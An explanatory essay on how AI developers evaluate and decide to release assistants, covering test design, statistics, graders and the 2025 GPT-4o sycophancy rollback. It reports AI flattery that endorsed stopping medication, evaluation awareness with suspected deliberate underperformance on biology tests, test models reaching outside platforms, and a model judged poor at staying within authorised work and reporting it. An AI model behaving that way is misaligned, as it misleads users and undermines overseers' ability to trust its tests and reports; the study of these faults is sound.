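# How developers test general-purpose AI assistants and decide whether to release them

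## What is tested before release, and in what order

General-purpose AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions, draft documents, write programs and give advice on almost any subject. Their developers often replace the models behind them, sometimes within a month or two. Before each replacement, the developer tests the new version on many kinds of everyday work, checks it for harmful behaviour, and decides whether to release, restrict, delay or withhold it. Each company has its own procedure. Outsiders know these procedures mainly from what the companies publish, especially system cards, in which they report a model's tests, safeguards and remaining risks.

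### The model and the assistant

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are fixed by training. A computer uses them to produce text in reply to text. People use an assistant, which combines the model with the company's instructions, tools and safeguards. The instructions include a system prompt, which is text the developer places before every conversation. Tools may let the assistant search the web, run programs or draw on earlier conversations. The safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers and can block them. Any of these parts can change how the assistant behaves while the weights stay the same.

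For about six weeks in March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. On 4 March the company lowered the default effort setting, which governs how long the model reasons before it answers, because long pauses made the program look frozen. On 26 March it introduced a change meant to clear the assistant's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program clear it again at every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that capped most final answers at 100 words. One test in a wider set later showed that this line reduced performance by 3%. The changes did not affect the API, through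 which outside software calls the same models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) noted that the model weights also stayed the same.

Only the clearing of old reasoning involved a software bug in this episode. Anthropic had tested the new prompt line for several weeks without finding any loss of quality, and its tests of the lower effort setting had shown only a slight loss. So even if a model passes its tests at launch, the assistant built on it may be noticeably different a month later. Anthropic has since committed to running a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to releasing riskier changes to users gradually.

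On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting extremist replies on the social network X after a change to its instructions. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, xAI blamed a few lines of those instructions, including one that told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts* quoted the company as also saying that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". This diagnosis is xAI's own, but the company based it on experiments in which it varied the instructions and compared the results.

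### From base model to release candidate

Developers first train a base model on a vast body of text. The base model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so developers turn it into a usable one through post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the post-training steps for ChatGPT. The company first fine-tunes the base model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to a prompt, reward signals rate the responses, and training adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The model's behaviour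 at the end of training depends heavily on how much each signal counts.

A release candidate is a trained version of the model that the company is considering for release. Developers test many earlier versions before they reach one. OpenAI tries small adjustments separately and then combines them in a single model, which it has to test again because changes that each look beneficial can do damage together. The company suspects that this happened in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

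Anthropic also tests snapshots, which are copies of a model from various points in its training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that some snapshots did better on tests concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others on tests of cyberattack or autonomous work, so Anthropic counted every snapshot's scores when it assessed dangerous capabilities. Several of the snapshots were "helpful-only" versions, without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. These versions are useful because testers cannot tell from a refusal whether the model was able to do the dangerous thing. The resulting scores suit a cautious judgement about danger, but they may come from a version that no customer will ever use.

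### One candidate's way through OpenAI's review

OpenAI's May 2025 account of the GPT-4o update also describes its review. The steps below are in the order OpenAI listed them, but its only firm requirement about order is that safety checks come before any trial with users.

Developers first run offline evaluations, which test the candidate model on a fixed set of prompts or tasks without live users. OpenAI's evaluations cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the company treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be. A program can check the answer to a sum, but answers to most everyday requests have to be judged, so developers use a grader, a person or another model that scores each answer by written criteria.

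What a test score means depends on how the developer chose the prompts. Challenging prompts are ones that earlier models answered badly. They show progress when easier tests no longer distinguish one model from the next, but OpenAI warns in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that failure rates on them are a poor guide to ordinary use. To measure ordinary use, the developer needs a representative sample, drawn at random from real conversations so that the mix of prompts matches what people ask. OpenAI also uses such samples for deployment simulation, in which the candidate model writes a new final reply in past ChatGPT conversations and OpenAI counts how often the new replies break the rules.

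Next, or at the same time, expert staff run spot checks, spending many hours in open-ended conversation with the candidate model and judging how it behaves. OpenAI informally calls these "vibe checks" and concedes that they involve taste. They are useful because nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for, whereas an offline evaluation can catch only the faults its designers thought of.

Safety evaluations check whether the candidate meets the company's safety bar. Some are blocking evaluations, meaning that a failure stops the release until the developer fixes the problem. In May 2025, OpenAI's blocking evaluations dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. OpenAI also tested how the model answered people asking about suicide or health. It tested for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception too, but used those tests mainly to track progress.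 It promised only after the GPT-4o episode to let such faults block a launch.

Two further checks apply only to some candidates. OpenAI examines whether releasing a frontier model, one that may be among the most capable in existence, could lead to severe harm such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. If the model's dangerous abilities pass a capability threshold, a level the developer has set in its own policy, the policy requires stronger safeguards. Frontier models, and models with risky new product features, also undergo red teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company deliberately try to make the assistant fail or cause harm. On this description, a modest update to an existing model could be released without either check.

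The A/B test comes last. OpenAI gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use with those of everyone else. Because these are ordinary users with ordinary problems, the test already releases the new version to part of the public.

Testers must also choose which configuration to test at each step, including whether to test the model alone or the whole assistant. OpenAI runs its tests for disallowed content on the model without the surrounding safeguards, to make sure that the model's own behaviour is good enough. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update of ChatGPT, reports that the share of acceptable answers to challenging prompts about sexual content fell from 97.0% for the previous production model to 91.4% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released the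 update and relied on an additional safeguard outside the model to keep graphic material from users. For the same card, the company ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which most people use, and tests of dangerous capability at the highest, where the model is most capable. Both choices are sensible, but they mean that two figures in the same document can describe rather different assistants.

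### The sequence at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's published sequence ends with a judgement about risk, whereas OpenAI's ended with users' reactions. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, specialist teams (one for biology, one for cybersecurity and a new one called Takeoff Intel) tested successive snapshots and wrote a report on their findings. A separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, then critiqued the report. Both documents went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes determinations under the company's safety framework, its published policy on thresholds, safeguards and who decides. The chief executive and the officer determined which of the framework's levels of protection the model required, and Anthropic released it under level 3. By May the last step had changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 says that the officer determines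 how the new model bears on the latest Risk Report, a periodic assessment of all the company's models together.

OpenAI was explaining how it chooses a better ChatGPT, and Anthropic how it decides what protections a powerful model needs, so the difference between their accounts doesn't show that Anthropic cares less about usefulness or OpenAI less about catastrophe. The Opus 4.6 card also covers ordinary capabilities, honesty, political bias and the wellbeing of users, and it draws on pilot use by staff and by outside customers who had opted in. The two companies' scores are harder to compare directly, because Anthropic says its Opus 4.8 results come from the final snapshot with safeguards included unless marked otherwise, whereas OpenAI's tests for disallowed content leave the outer safeguards off.

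Google's *Evaluate model and system for safety*, last updated in November 2024, is an older and more general account. It advises outside developers and is modelled on Google's practice with Gemini. It starts with development evaluations, which the model's builders run throughout training to see how far they are from the launch criteria. A group outside the building team then runs assurance evaluations at major milestones. That group guards its test data closely and passes back only general findings, so that the builders cannot train the model to the test, even by accident. The scheme also includes red teaming and evaluations by independent experts. Anthropic similarly uses a second team to criticise the first, but that team reviews a report, while Google's group runs its own tests.

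### Who meets the new version

"Release" covers several different events, the first of which is internal use, when staff work with the new model before customers can. OpenAI now covers internal use in a separate section of its system cards, including the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Models that act through tools can endanger people outside the company even at this stage. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) mentions incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which test versions got into other organisations' online platforms.

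Under limited access, the developer chooses who outside the company can use the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners in June 2026, at the request of the US government, and planned general availability for the following weeks. A developer can also offer the same model as separate assistants for different groups of users. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model. Fable is on general sale, while Mythos, which has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, is available only to organisations that Anthropic has approved.

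General release opens the product to anyone who signs up, including children, people in distress and people with bad intentions. These users can at least know that the product is new, whereas after an unannounced update to a live product, people go on using an assistant they think they know. OpenAI did not proactively announce the GPT-4o update of April 2025 because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since become more open about such changes. The August 2026 update of ChatGPT had its own system card, and so did the October update that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers.

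### What the decision has to settle

A release decision depends on whether the model is useful, whether it is safe enough, and how confident the developer is in both judgements. Capability tests, spot checks and A/B tests mostly assess usefulness. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 in November 2026, its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* cited results on challenging everyday tasks and on professional work. Safety evaluations and red teaming assess safety, and usefulness does not make up for poor safety. OpenAI had held back the preceding candidate, GPT-6.1 Astra, because by Bloomberg's account it was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what work it had done.

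The question of confidence is the hardest, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Anthropic found "concerning hints" of it in Opus 4.8, with apparently modest effects on behaviour. OpenAI reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra underperformed on biology tests for this reason. Outside testers' mixed results are compatible with that suspicion but do not establish it.

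Tests can also give conflicting results. In simulated conversations about self-harm, which OpenAI had designed to be difficult, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% with the previous ChatGPT model to 90.1% with the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant decline. In trials with live users, OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm. The simulation may have exaggerated a weakness that rarely appears in real conversations, or the live trial may have been too small to show a rare failure. OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy afterwards.

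## Choosing everyday tasks and combining the scores

People ask general-purpose assistants for help with almost anything, so developers building offline evaluations have to sort requests into categories, collect test tasks for each, and decide how much each category counts. They sort by what users ask for, by occupation, or by the ability a task requires, and these schemes lead to very different test sets.

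### What users ask for

In 2022 OpenAI sorted the prompts it had collected for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, into ten categories. Open-ended text generation made up about 46% of the prompts and open question answering about 12%, with smaller shares for brainstorming, chat, rewriting and summarising. The prompts came from users of the company's API, a far smaller group than the public that later used ChatGPT.

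OpenAI's researchers now use a finer scheme of 24 categories. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) applied a version of it to about 1.1 million random conversations from consumer accounts. They had a language model classify one message from each conversation, using the ten preceding messages as context because a request such as "10 more" is meaningless by itself. By mid-2025, practical guidance, which includes tutoring and how-to advice, made up about 29% of use. Seeking information and writing made up about 24% each, and computer programming only 4.2%. About two-thirds of the writing requests were to edit, translate or summarize text the user supplied, so a test set of requests for new essays would miss most writing requests.

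A developer can copy these proportions into its test set, but they go out of date quickly. Writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT use in a single year, while information seeking rose from 14% to 24%. The proportions also differ between products. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT use, but an earlier study found that it made up 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the gap partly to different users. Their ChatGPT sample leaves out users who gave their age as under 18, people who had not logged in, and all business and education accounts, so it is a poor guide to how schools and companies use the product.

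Use seems to vary by country as well. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), practical guidance makes up 14.7% of the Australian conversations, against 28.8% worldwide. Some of that gap may come from the sample, because the Australian figures use WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a third-party chatbot whose users agreed to share them. A separate study, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), covers 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It found needs, such as religion and earning money online, that a fixed set of categories puts under generic headings. A new model could become worse at answering religious questions without visibly changing the score for "seeking information". Sorting conversations differently would show other needs. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a Microsoft study, sorts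 them into paid work, schooling, household tasks and personal care.

### What people are paid to do

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built a test set for OpenAI based on 44 occupations in the American economy. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the largest total wages, provided that a language model judged at least 60% of the occupation's tasks to be digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with a request and a finished piece of work for comparison.

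To score a model, graders from the same occupation compared its work with the professional's, without being told which was which. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, as good as or better than the professional's on 47.6% of a 220-task subset. That subset has five tasks for every occupation, so a plain average gives each occupation the same weight, regardless of how many people work in it.

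GDPval tasks are much longer than most chat requests, taking a professional about seven hours on average, and they come with full instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed context from the prompts, cutting them to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. Ordinary users seldom write full instructions, so the shortened version may be a better guide to everyday use.

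In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reject using shares of GDP to choose tasks. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can profit from the most capable models, so they test eleven domains, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately omit government, real estate and insurance. In a follow-up, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval for choosing tasks by GDP share. Their argument is reasonable if the aim is to track the most advanced abilities. It is much weaker as a guide to deciding whether to replace a mass-market assistant, and GDPval partly shares this weakness, since 73% of consumer ChatGPT messages in June 2025 had no apparent connection with paid work.

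### What abilities a task requires

In 2022, researchers at Stanford University tried to make coverage systematic with HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models). They used a grid of 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions or summarising news, and seven metrics: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The grid showed gaps in testing and kept a good accuracy score from hiding a bad toxicity score.

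HELM's scenarios were mostly short text tasks, and developers have since moved to longer ones in which the model uses tools. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has a long chapter on capabilities, divided into areas such as software engineering, mathematics, long documents, web research, images, professional work, healthcare and languages. The card covers harmfulness and honesty in separate chapters with their own tests, whereas HELM would have measured them on the same scenarios as accuracy.

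Grouping tests by ability helps engineers diagnose problems. If long-document scores fall, for example, they have an idea where to look. But the groups match ordinary use less closely. The Opus 5 chapter has no section on everyday correspondence, how-to advice or tutoring, although these are among the most common uses of ChatGPT. Anthropic may well test them without publishing the results, but the published scores could all rise even if the model became a worse tutor.

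### Frequency and stakes

The simplest way to combine the category scores is to weight each one by its category's share of use. If health questions make up 5% of use, for example, they count for 5% of the combined score, even if they are the only category in which a release candidate does no better than its predecessor.

| Category | Share of use | Change in score (points) | Contribution to average (points) |
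|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Writing | 40% | +3 | +1.2 |
| Information seeking | 40% | +3 | +1.2 |
| Coding | 15% | +2 | +0.3 |
| Health | 5% | −10 | −0.5 |
| Total | 100% | | +2.2 |

The weighted average rises by 2.2 points while health gets much worse. The average correctly reflects that a randomly chosen message gets a better answer. But with these weights, the health score could fall by as much as 54 points before the average stopped rising, so a developer who looked only at the average could miss a large decline in health.

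Weighting by stakes gives more influence to categories in which a bad answer does more damage. In this example, a health message would have to count for 5.4 times as much as any other message to cancel the overall gain. Usage data can't settle whether it should, because that is a question of values. GDPval puts a dollar value on its tasks, from $8.53 to more than $32,000, by multiplying the time a task takes by the median wage for the occupation. That is the cost of the labour, and the damage from a mistake can be far larger or smaller. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of savings leave out the cost of catastrophic errors. When they had experts rate the severity of GPT-5's failures, about 3% were rated catastrophic, a label that covered errors such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. Such a failure counts the same in the headline win rate as a report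 slightly less detailed than the professional's.

A developer can avoid having to decide how much harm a gain elsewhere would justify by setting a minimum score for each category, so that no improvement in writing can make up for a large drop in the health score. This seems the better rule for a release decision, but someone still has to choose the minimums, and the developer has to measure every category well enough to enforce them.

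Public rankings usually report an average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index built from nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon led version 5 of the index with 59 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5. But it scored lower on knowledge work than Meta's Muse Wonder, which was nine points behind it overall. The overall ranking could therefore mislead an office choosing an assistant for its staff.

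The same problem arises within a single task when graders check many criteria. On a set of legal assignments by the company Harvey, Claude Opus 5 met 93.74% of the criteria on average, but it met every criterion in only 23.58% of the assignments. The second figure is closer to what a law firm needs to know if it wants to send out the work unchecked, although the first makes the product seem nearly finished.

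### Checking each category for losses

A regression is a loss of quality in something the previous model did well. A developer that sets a floor for each of 20 categories has to make 20 comparisons, and chance alone can make some of them look bad. Suppose it flags any change so large that chance would produce one like it only 5% of the time. If the categories are independent and nothing has really changed, the probability of no false alarm is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the probability of at least one is about 64%.

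One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. With a limit of 0.25% per category, the chance of any false alarm across all 20 falls to about 5%. Such corrections can change conclusions considerably. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, applies one to a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other are not statistically significant.

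A stricter limit also makes real losses harder to detect. Statisticians call the probability of detecting a real change of a given size the power of a test. For two separate sets of prompts, one for each model, the number needed per model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to 80% power. For a fall from 90% to 88%, the formula gives about 3,800 prompts per model. This is for one category, and the Bonferroni limit for 20 categories raises it to about 7,300. With 500 prompts per model and no correction, the test would detect the same fall only about 17% of the time. "No significant regression" in a small category is thus very weak evidence that nothing got worse.

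Developers can use far fewer prompts if they give both models the same ones. Some prompts are harder than others for both models, and a paired comparison removes this shared variation. The number of prompts needed depends on how often the models disagree. Suppose the old model succeeds where the new one fails on 4% of prompts, and the reverse happens on 2%. The net loss is still two points, but about 1,200 prompts are now enough to detect it with 80% power. If the two models' errors were unrelated, they would disagree on nearly 20% of prompts, and pairing would barely reduce the number needed. Successive versions of the same assistant usually share many weaknesses, so the reduction should often be large.

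Miller recommends such question-by-question comparisons in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). For pass-or-fail results, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests McNemar's test, a method from 1947 that uses only the prompts on which one model passes and the other fails.

These calculations assume that each prompt is a separate piece of evidence, but five rewordings of one question are not separate, since a model that fails one will probably fail the others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software understates standard errors, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty, by 40 to 60%. At that level of understatement, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time would raise one 24% to 43% of the time.

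*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also compares two sets of answers from the same model, a check any developer could copy. Because the model hasn't changed, every difference the test flags is a false alarm, so the developer can measure how often false alarms occur. The method also sets in advance the largest difference that counts as equivalent. The developer then has to show that a release candidate's losses lie within that margin, so the candidate can't pass just because the test was too small to detect them.

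### When a test wears out

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 96.0% of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, leaving about 20 on which a successor could improve. At that point, defects in the test can matter as much as differences between models. Anthropic dropped 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild existing software, because even the original program failed more than a tenth of the hidden checks on those tasks.

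As models near the top scores on existing tests, test-makers write harder ones. Artificial Analysis now lists 14 former tests as "legacy", including several that were standard a year or two earlier. When GDPx launched, the best model scored just 12%. Test-makers can also rate models by comparing them with each other, which leaves no maximum score. Artificial Analysis does this in its version of GDPval, which uses Elo ratings, as chess does. It rated Opus 5 at 1861 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1736. Under the usual Elo formula, that gap means graders would prefer Opus 5's work about two times in three, but the ratings don't measure whether either model's work is good enough to use.

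A saturated test can still help detect regressions. If the next model scored 90% on SWE-bench Verified, the fall would be clear even with only 500 problems. Developers therefore have a reason to keep running old tests alongside new ones, even when the old tests no longer show progress.

Contamination is harder to see in the scores. It occurs when a model has already been exposed to the test questions or answers, usually in its training data. A high score may then partly reflect memory. A model with web access can also find the answers during the test. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the test. It also had another Claude model check the transcripts for signs that Opus 5 had found an answer online, and marked confirmed cases as wrong.

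New questions protect better against contamination, but they make for smaller tests. ArxivMath takes its problems from recent mathematics papers, and Anthropic used the June 2026 set because Opus 5's knowledge ends in May. That set has 49 problems, so each is worth about two percentage points. Keeping questions private is another protection. On assignments that Harvey had kept private, Opus 5 met every criterion 11.7% of the time, about half its rate on the public ones. Contamination could explain the gap, but the model met slightly more of the individual criteria on the private set (94.1%), so the private assignments may instead have had more criteria, or one that the model often missed. Anthropic had also run the public set with its own testing software, which makes the two rates harder to compare.

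### Graders and long answers

Graders often disagree. On GDPval, two human experts agreed about which piece of work was better 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Anthropic notes that on DRACO, a test of research reports, changing the automated grader can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the models' ranking. A developer checking whether a new model scores two points lower than the old one must therefore use the same grader for both.

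This doesn't help if the grader favours a style that only one of the models has. A recent example is HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations written by physicians. A model checks each answer against a list of criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to satisfy them. OpenAI, which developed the test, therefore adjusts the scores for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) explains that the adjustment subtracts 0.0000294 for every character beyond 2,000, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each additional 1,000 characters lowers the score by nearly three percentage points.

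| Model | Original score | Length-adjusted score | Implied average length (characters) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.4% | 59.8% | 6,600 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 70.3% | 66.0% | 3,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.3% | 57.4% | 3,000 |

Anthropic reported the scores, and the lengths are calculated from the formula. Before the adjustment, Opus 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 13 points and also beats Mythos 5. Afterwards, it leads Opus 4.8 by 2.4 points and is well behind Mythos 5. Some of the extra text may be medically useful, so the adjusted score is not necessarily the correct one. But much of the apparent gain over Opus 4.8 came with answers more than twice as long, which a busy doctor might not consider an improvement.

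The adjustment gives developers a new target. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system whose developers told it to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, partly because of the penalty. Its average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and its score rose. Under the formula, that reduction would add 4.7 points even if the medical content stayed the same. In the developers' data, answers below 2,000 characters scored worst because they left out points the graders were looking for.

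Graders can also penalise a model for doing too much. FrontierCode, a programming test, marks down changes beyond what the task requires. Opus 5 got its best score on the main set, 53.4%, at medium effort. It scored lower at the highest effort settings because it tended to tidy up code it hadn't been asked to change. Anthropic recovered most of the loss by adding a short instruction to stay within the task, but published the scores from runs without that instruction.

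## Test scores, expert judgement and user preference

Offline evaluations miss faults that nobody thought to test for, but they are a developer's most exact evidence on what they do test, because the developer can repeat the comparison between the old and new versions as often as it likes.

Spot checks can catch such faults. But a few experts get through only a small number of conversations, which they choose themselves, so their impressions are a poor guide to how often a fault will occur.

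A/B tests measure how users react. Users are good at judging whether a recipe worked or a program ran, but worse at judging a medical explanation, since they asked for it because they didn't know the answer. With enough users, a developer can estimate their preferences very precisely and still not know whether the answers were true or helped anyone.

In April 2025 these kinds of evidence conflicted at OpenAI, and the company went with its users.

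### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had launched it in May 2024 and issued five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year. For the April update, engineers built many versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that users in the A/B tests preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

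The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, better use of memory (what the assistant retains from earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal in training, based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them when it shouldn't. The new signal was a reasonable addition, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people also tend to reward agreement, and reinforcement learning then produces more of it.

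Offline evaluations of the update, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, but some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The team may have discussed the fault among themselves while the formal review recorded only a vaguer unease. The difference matters because managers can set aside unease more easily than a named fault that the company's own Model Spec forbids.

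OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the assistant, but that work was not yet part of the review. The company therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores and satisfied users solely because some testers had doubts. It launched the update and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

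The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them absurdly. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports of more serious problems, including a reply that endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

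OpenAI offered its diagnosis as an early assessment. Its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company reached much the same conclusion. One of OpenAI's model designers also said publicly that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. As Georgetown Law noted in July 2025, OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

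User ratings may well explain why GPT-4o suddenly got worse, but they are probably not the main reason why assistants flatter people. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models, using three different tests. After learning from example answers, but before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of their final sycophancy. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These results don't rule out OpenAI's thumbs-up signal as a cause of GPT-4o's change, since OpenAI is a far larger company and added the signal to an existing training recipe. But they suggest that developers should test every release candidate for sycophancy, even when its training used no new user feedback.

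### Why an A/B test can miss harm

Suppose that 55% of users prefer the new version in 98% of chats, and that only 10% prefer it in the other 2%, where it gives harmful answers. Its overall share of the vote is

0.98 × 55% + 0.02 × 10% = 54.1%

and it wins comfortably. Even if every user in the harmful chats rejected it, it would still get 53.9%. With the original preferences, harmful chats would have to exceed 11% of the total before the new version lost. In April 2025 ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so even if each had held just one chat a week, 2% would have come to 10 million chats.

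If the developer knew which chats to check, it could count them separately and see that users disliked the new version there. This doesn't work for flattery, because the users it harms may approve of it. If 80% of users in the harmful chats prefer the flattering answer, the overall share preferring the new version rises to 55.5%, and a separate count makes the update look most successful in the harmful chats.

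Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found experimental evidence that people do react in this way. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or sided with the community. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Across the experiments, those who got sycophantic replies rated themselves 25% to 62% more in the right than the others, and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were smallest in the live conversations.

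The same participants trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants also rated the sycophantic model's responses 9% higher in quality. According to Fortune (2026), participants rated both models' replies as about equally objective, so many may not have noticed the flattery. An A/B test that counts ratings and return visits would have favoured the sycophantic model on both. The experiments are limited because they measured what people said they would do and compared two models built to differ sharply, whereas an A/B test usually compares similar ones.

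OpenAI treats return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful, and often they must be. But heavy use can also accompany poor wellbeing. When OpenAI researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may use it more. Either way, a rise in daily use can't by itself count as an improvement.

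It is still unclear why users liked HH in the trial but complained within hours of the launch. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may have been a minority too small to have much effect on the average vote. People may also like praise in a single chat but find it irritating after several days, which would fit OpenAI's admission that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

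### Should expert doubts be able to stop a release?

After the rollback OpenAI committed itself to blocking launches on the strength of qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". The company did not set out a formal argument for this, but one can be reconstructed from its account:

1. Some faults in ordinary behaviour are so serious that a developer should not release a model that has them.
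2. Offline evaluations will miss some of these faults, because nobody has written a test for them.
3. A/B tests will miss some of the same faults, because they are rare or because users like them.
4. Expert testers sometimes notice faults that both kinds of test have missed.
5. If good scores always override the testers' doubts, those doubts can never stop a release when they are the only warning.
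6. Holding a release for investigation is worth the cost, given the harm it may prevent.
7. Therefore, expert doubts should be able to hold a release until the developer has investigated them, even when the scores are good.

The conclusion is only that testers should be able to delay a release. It doesn't cover what the developer should do if the investigation finds nothing.

The GPT-4o episode shows that test scores and user votes can both miss a serious fault. It is much weaker evidence that experts reliably notice one. The expert testers were right in this case, but people remember a warning better when a failure follows it. OpenAI's account doesn't include how often testers had felt uneasy about models that turned out to be fine, so nobody can judge how reliable their unease is.

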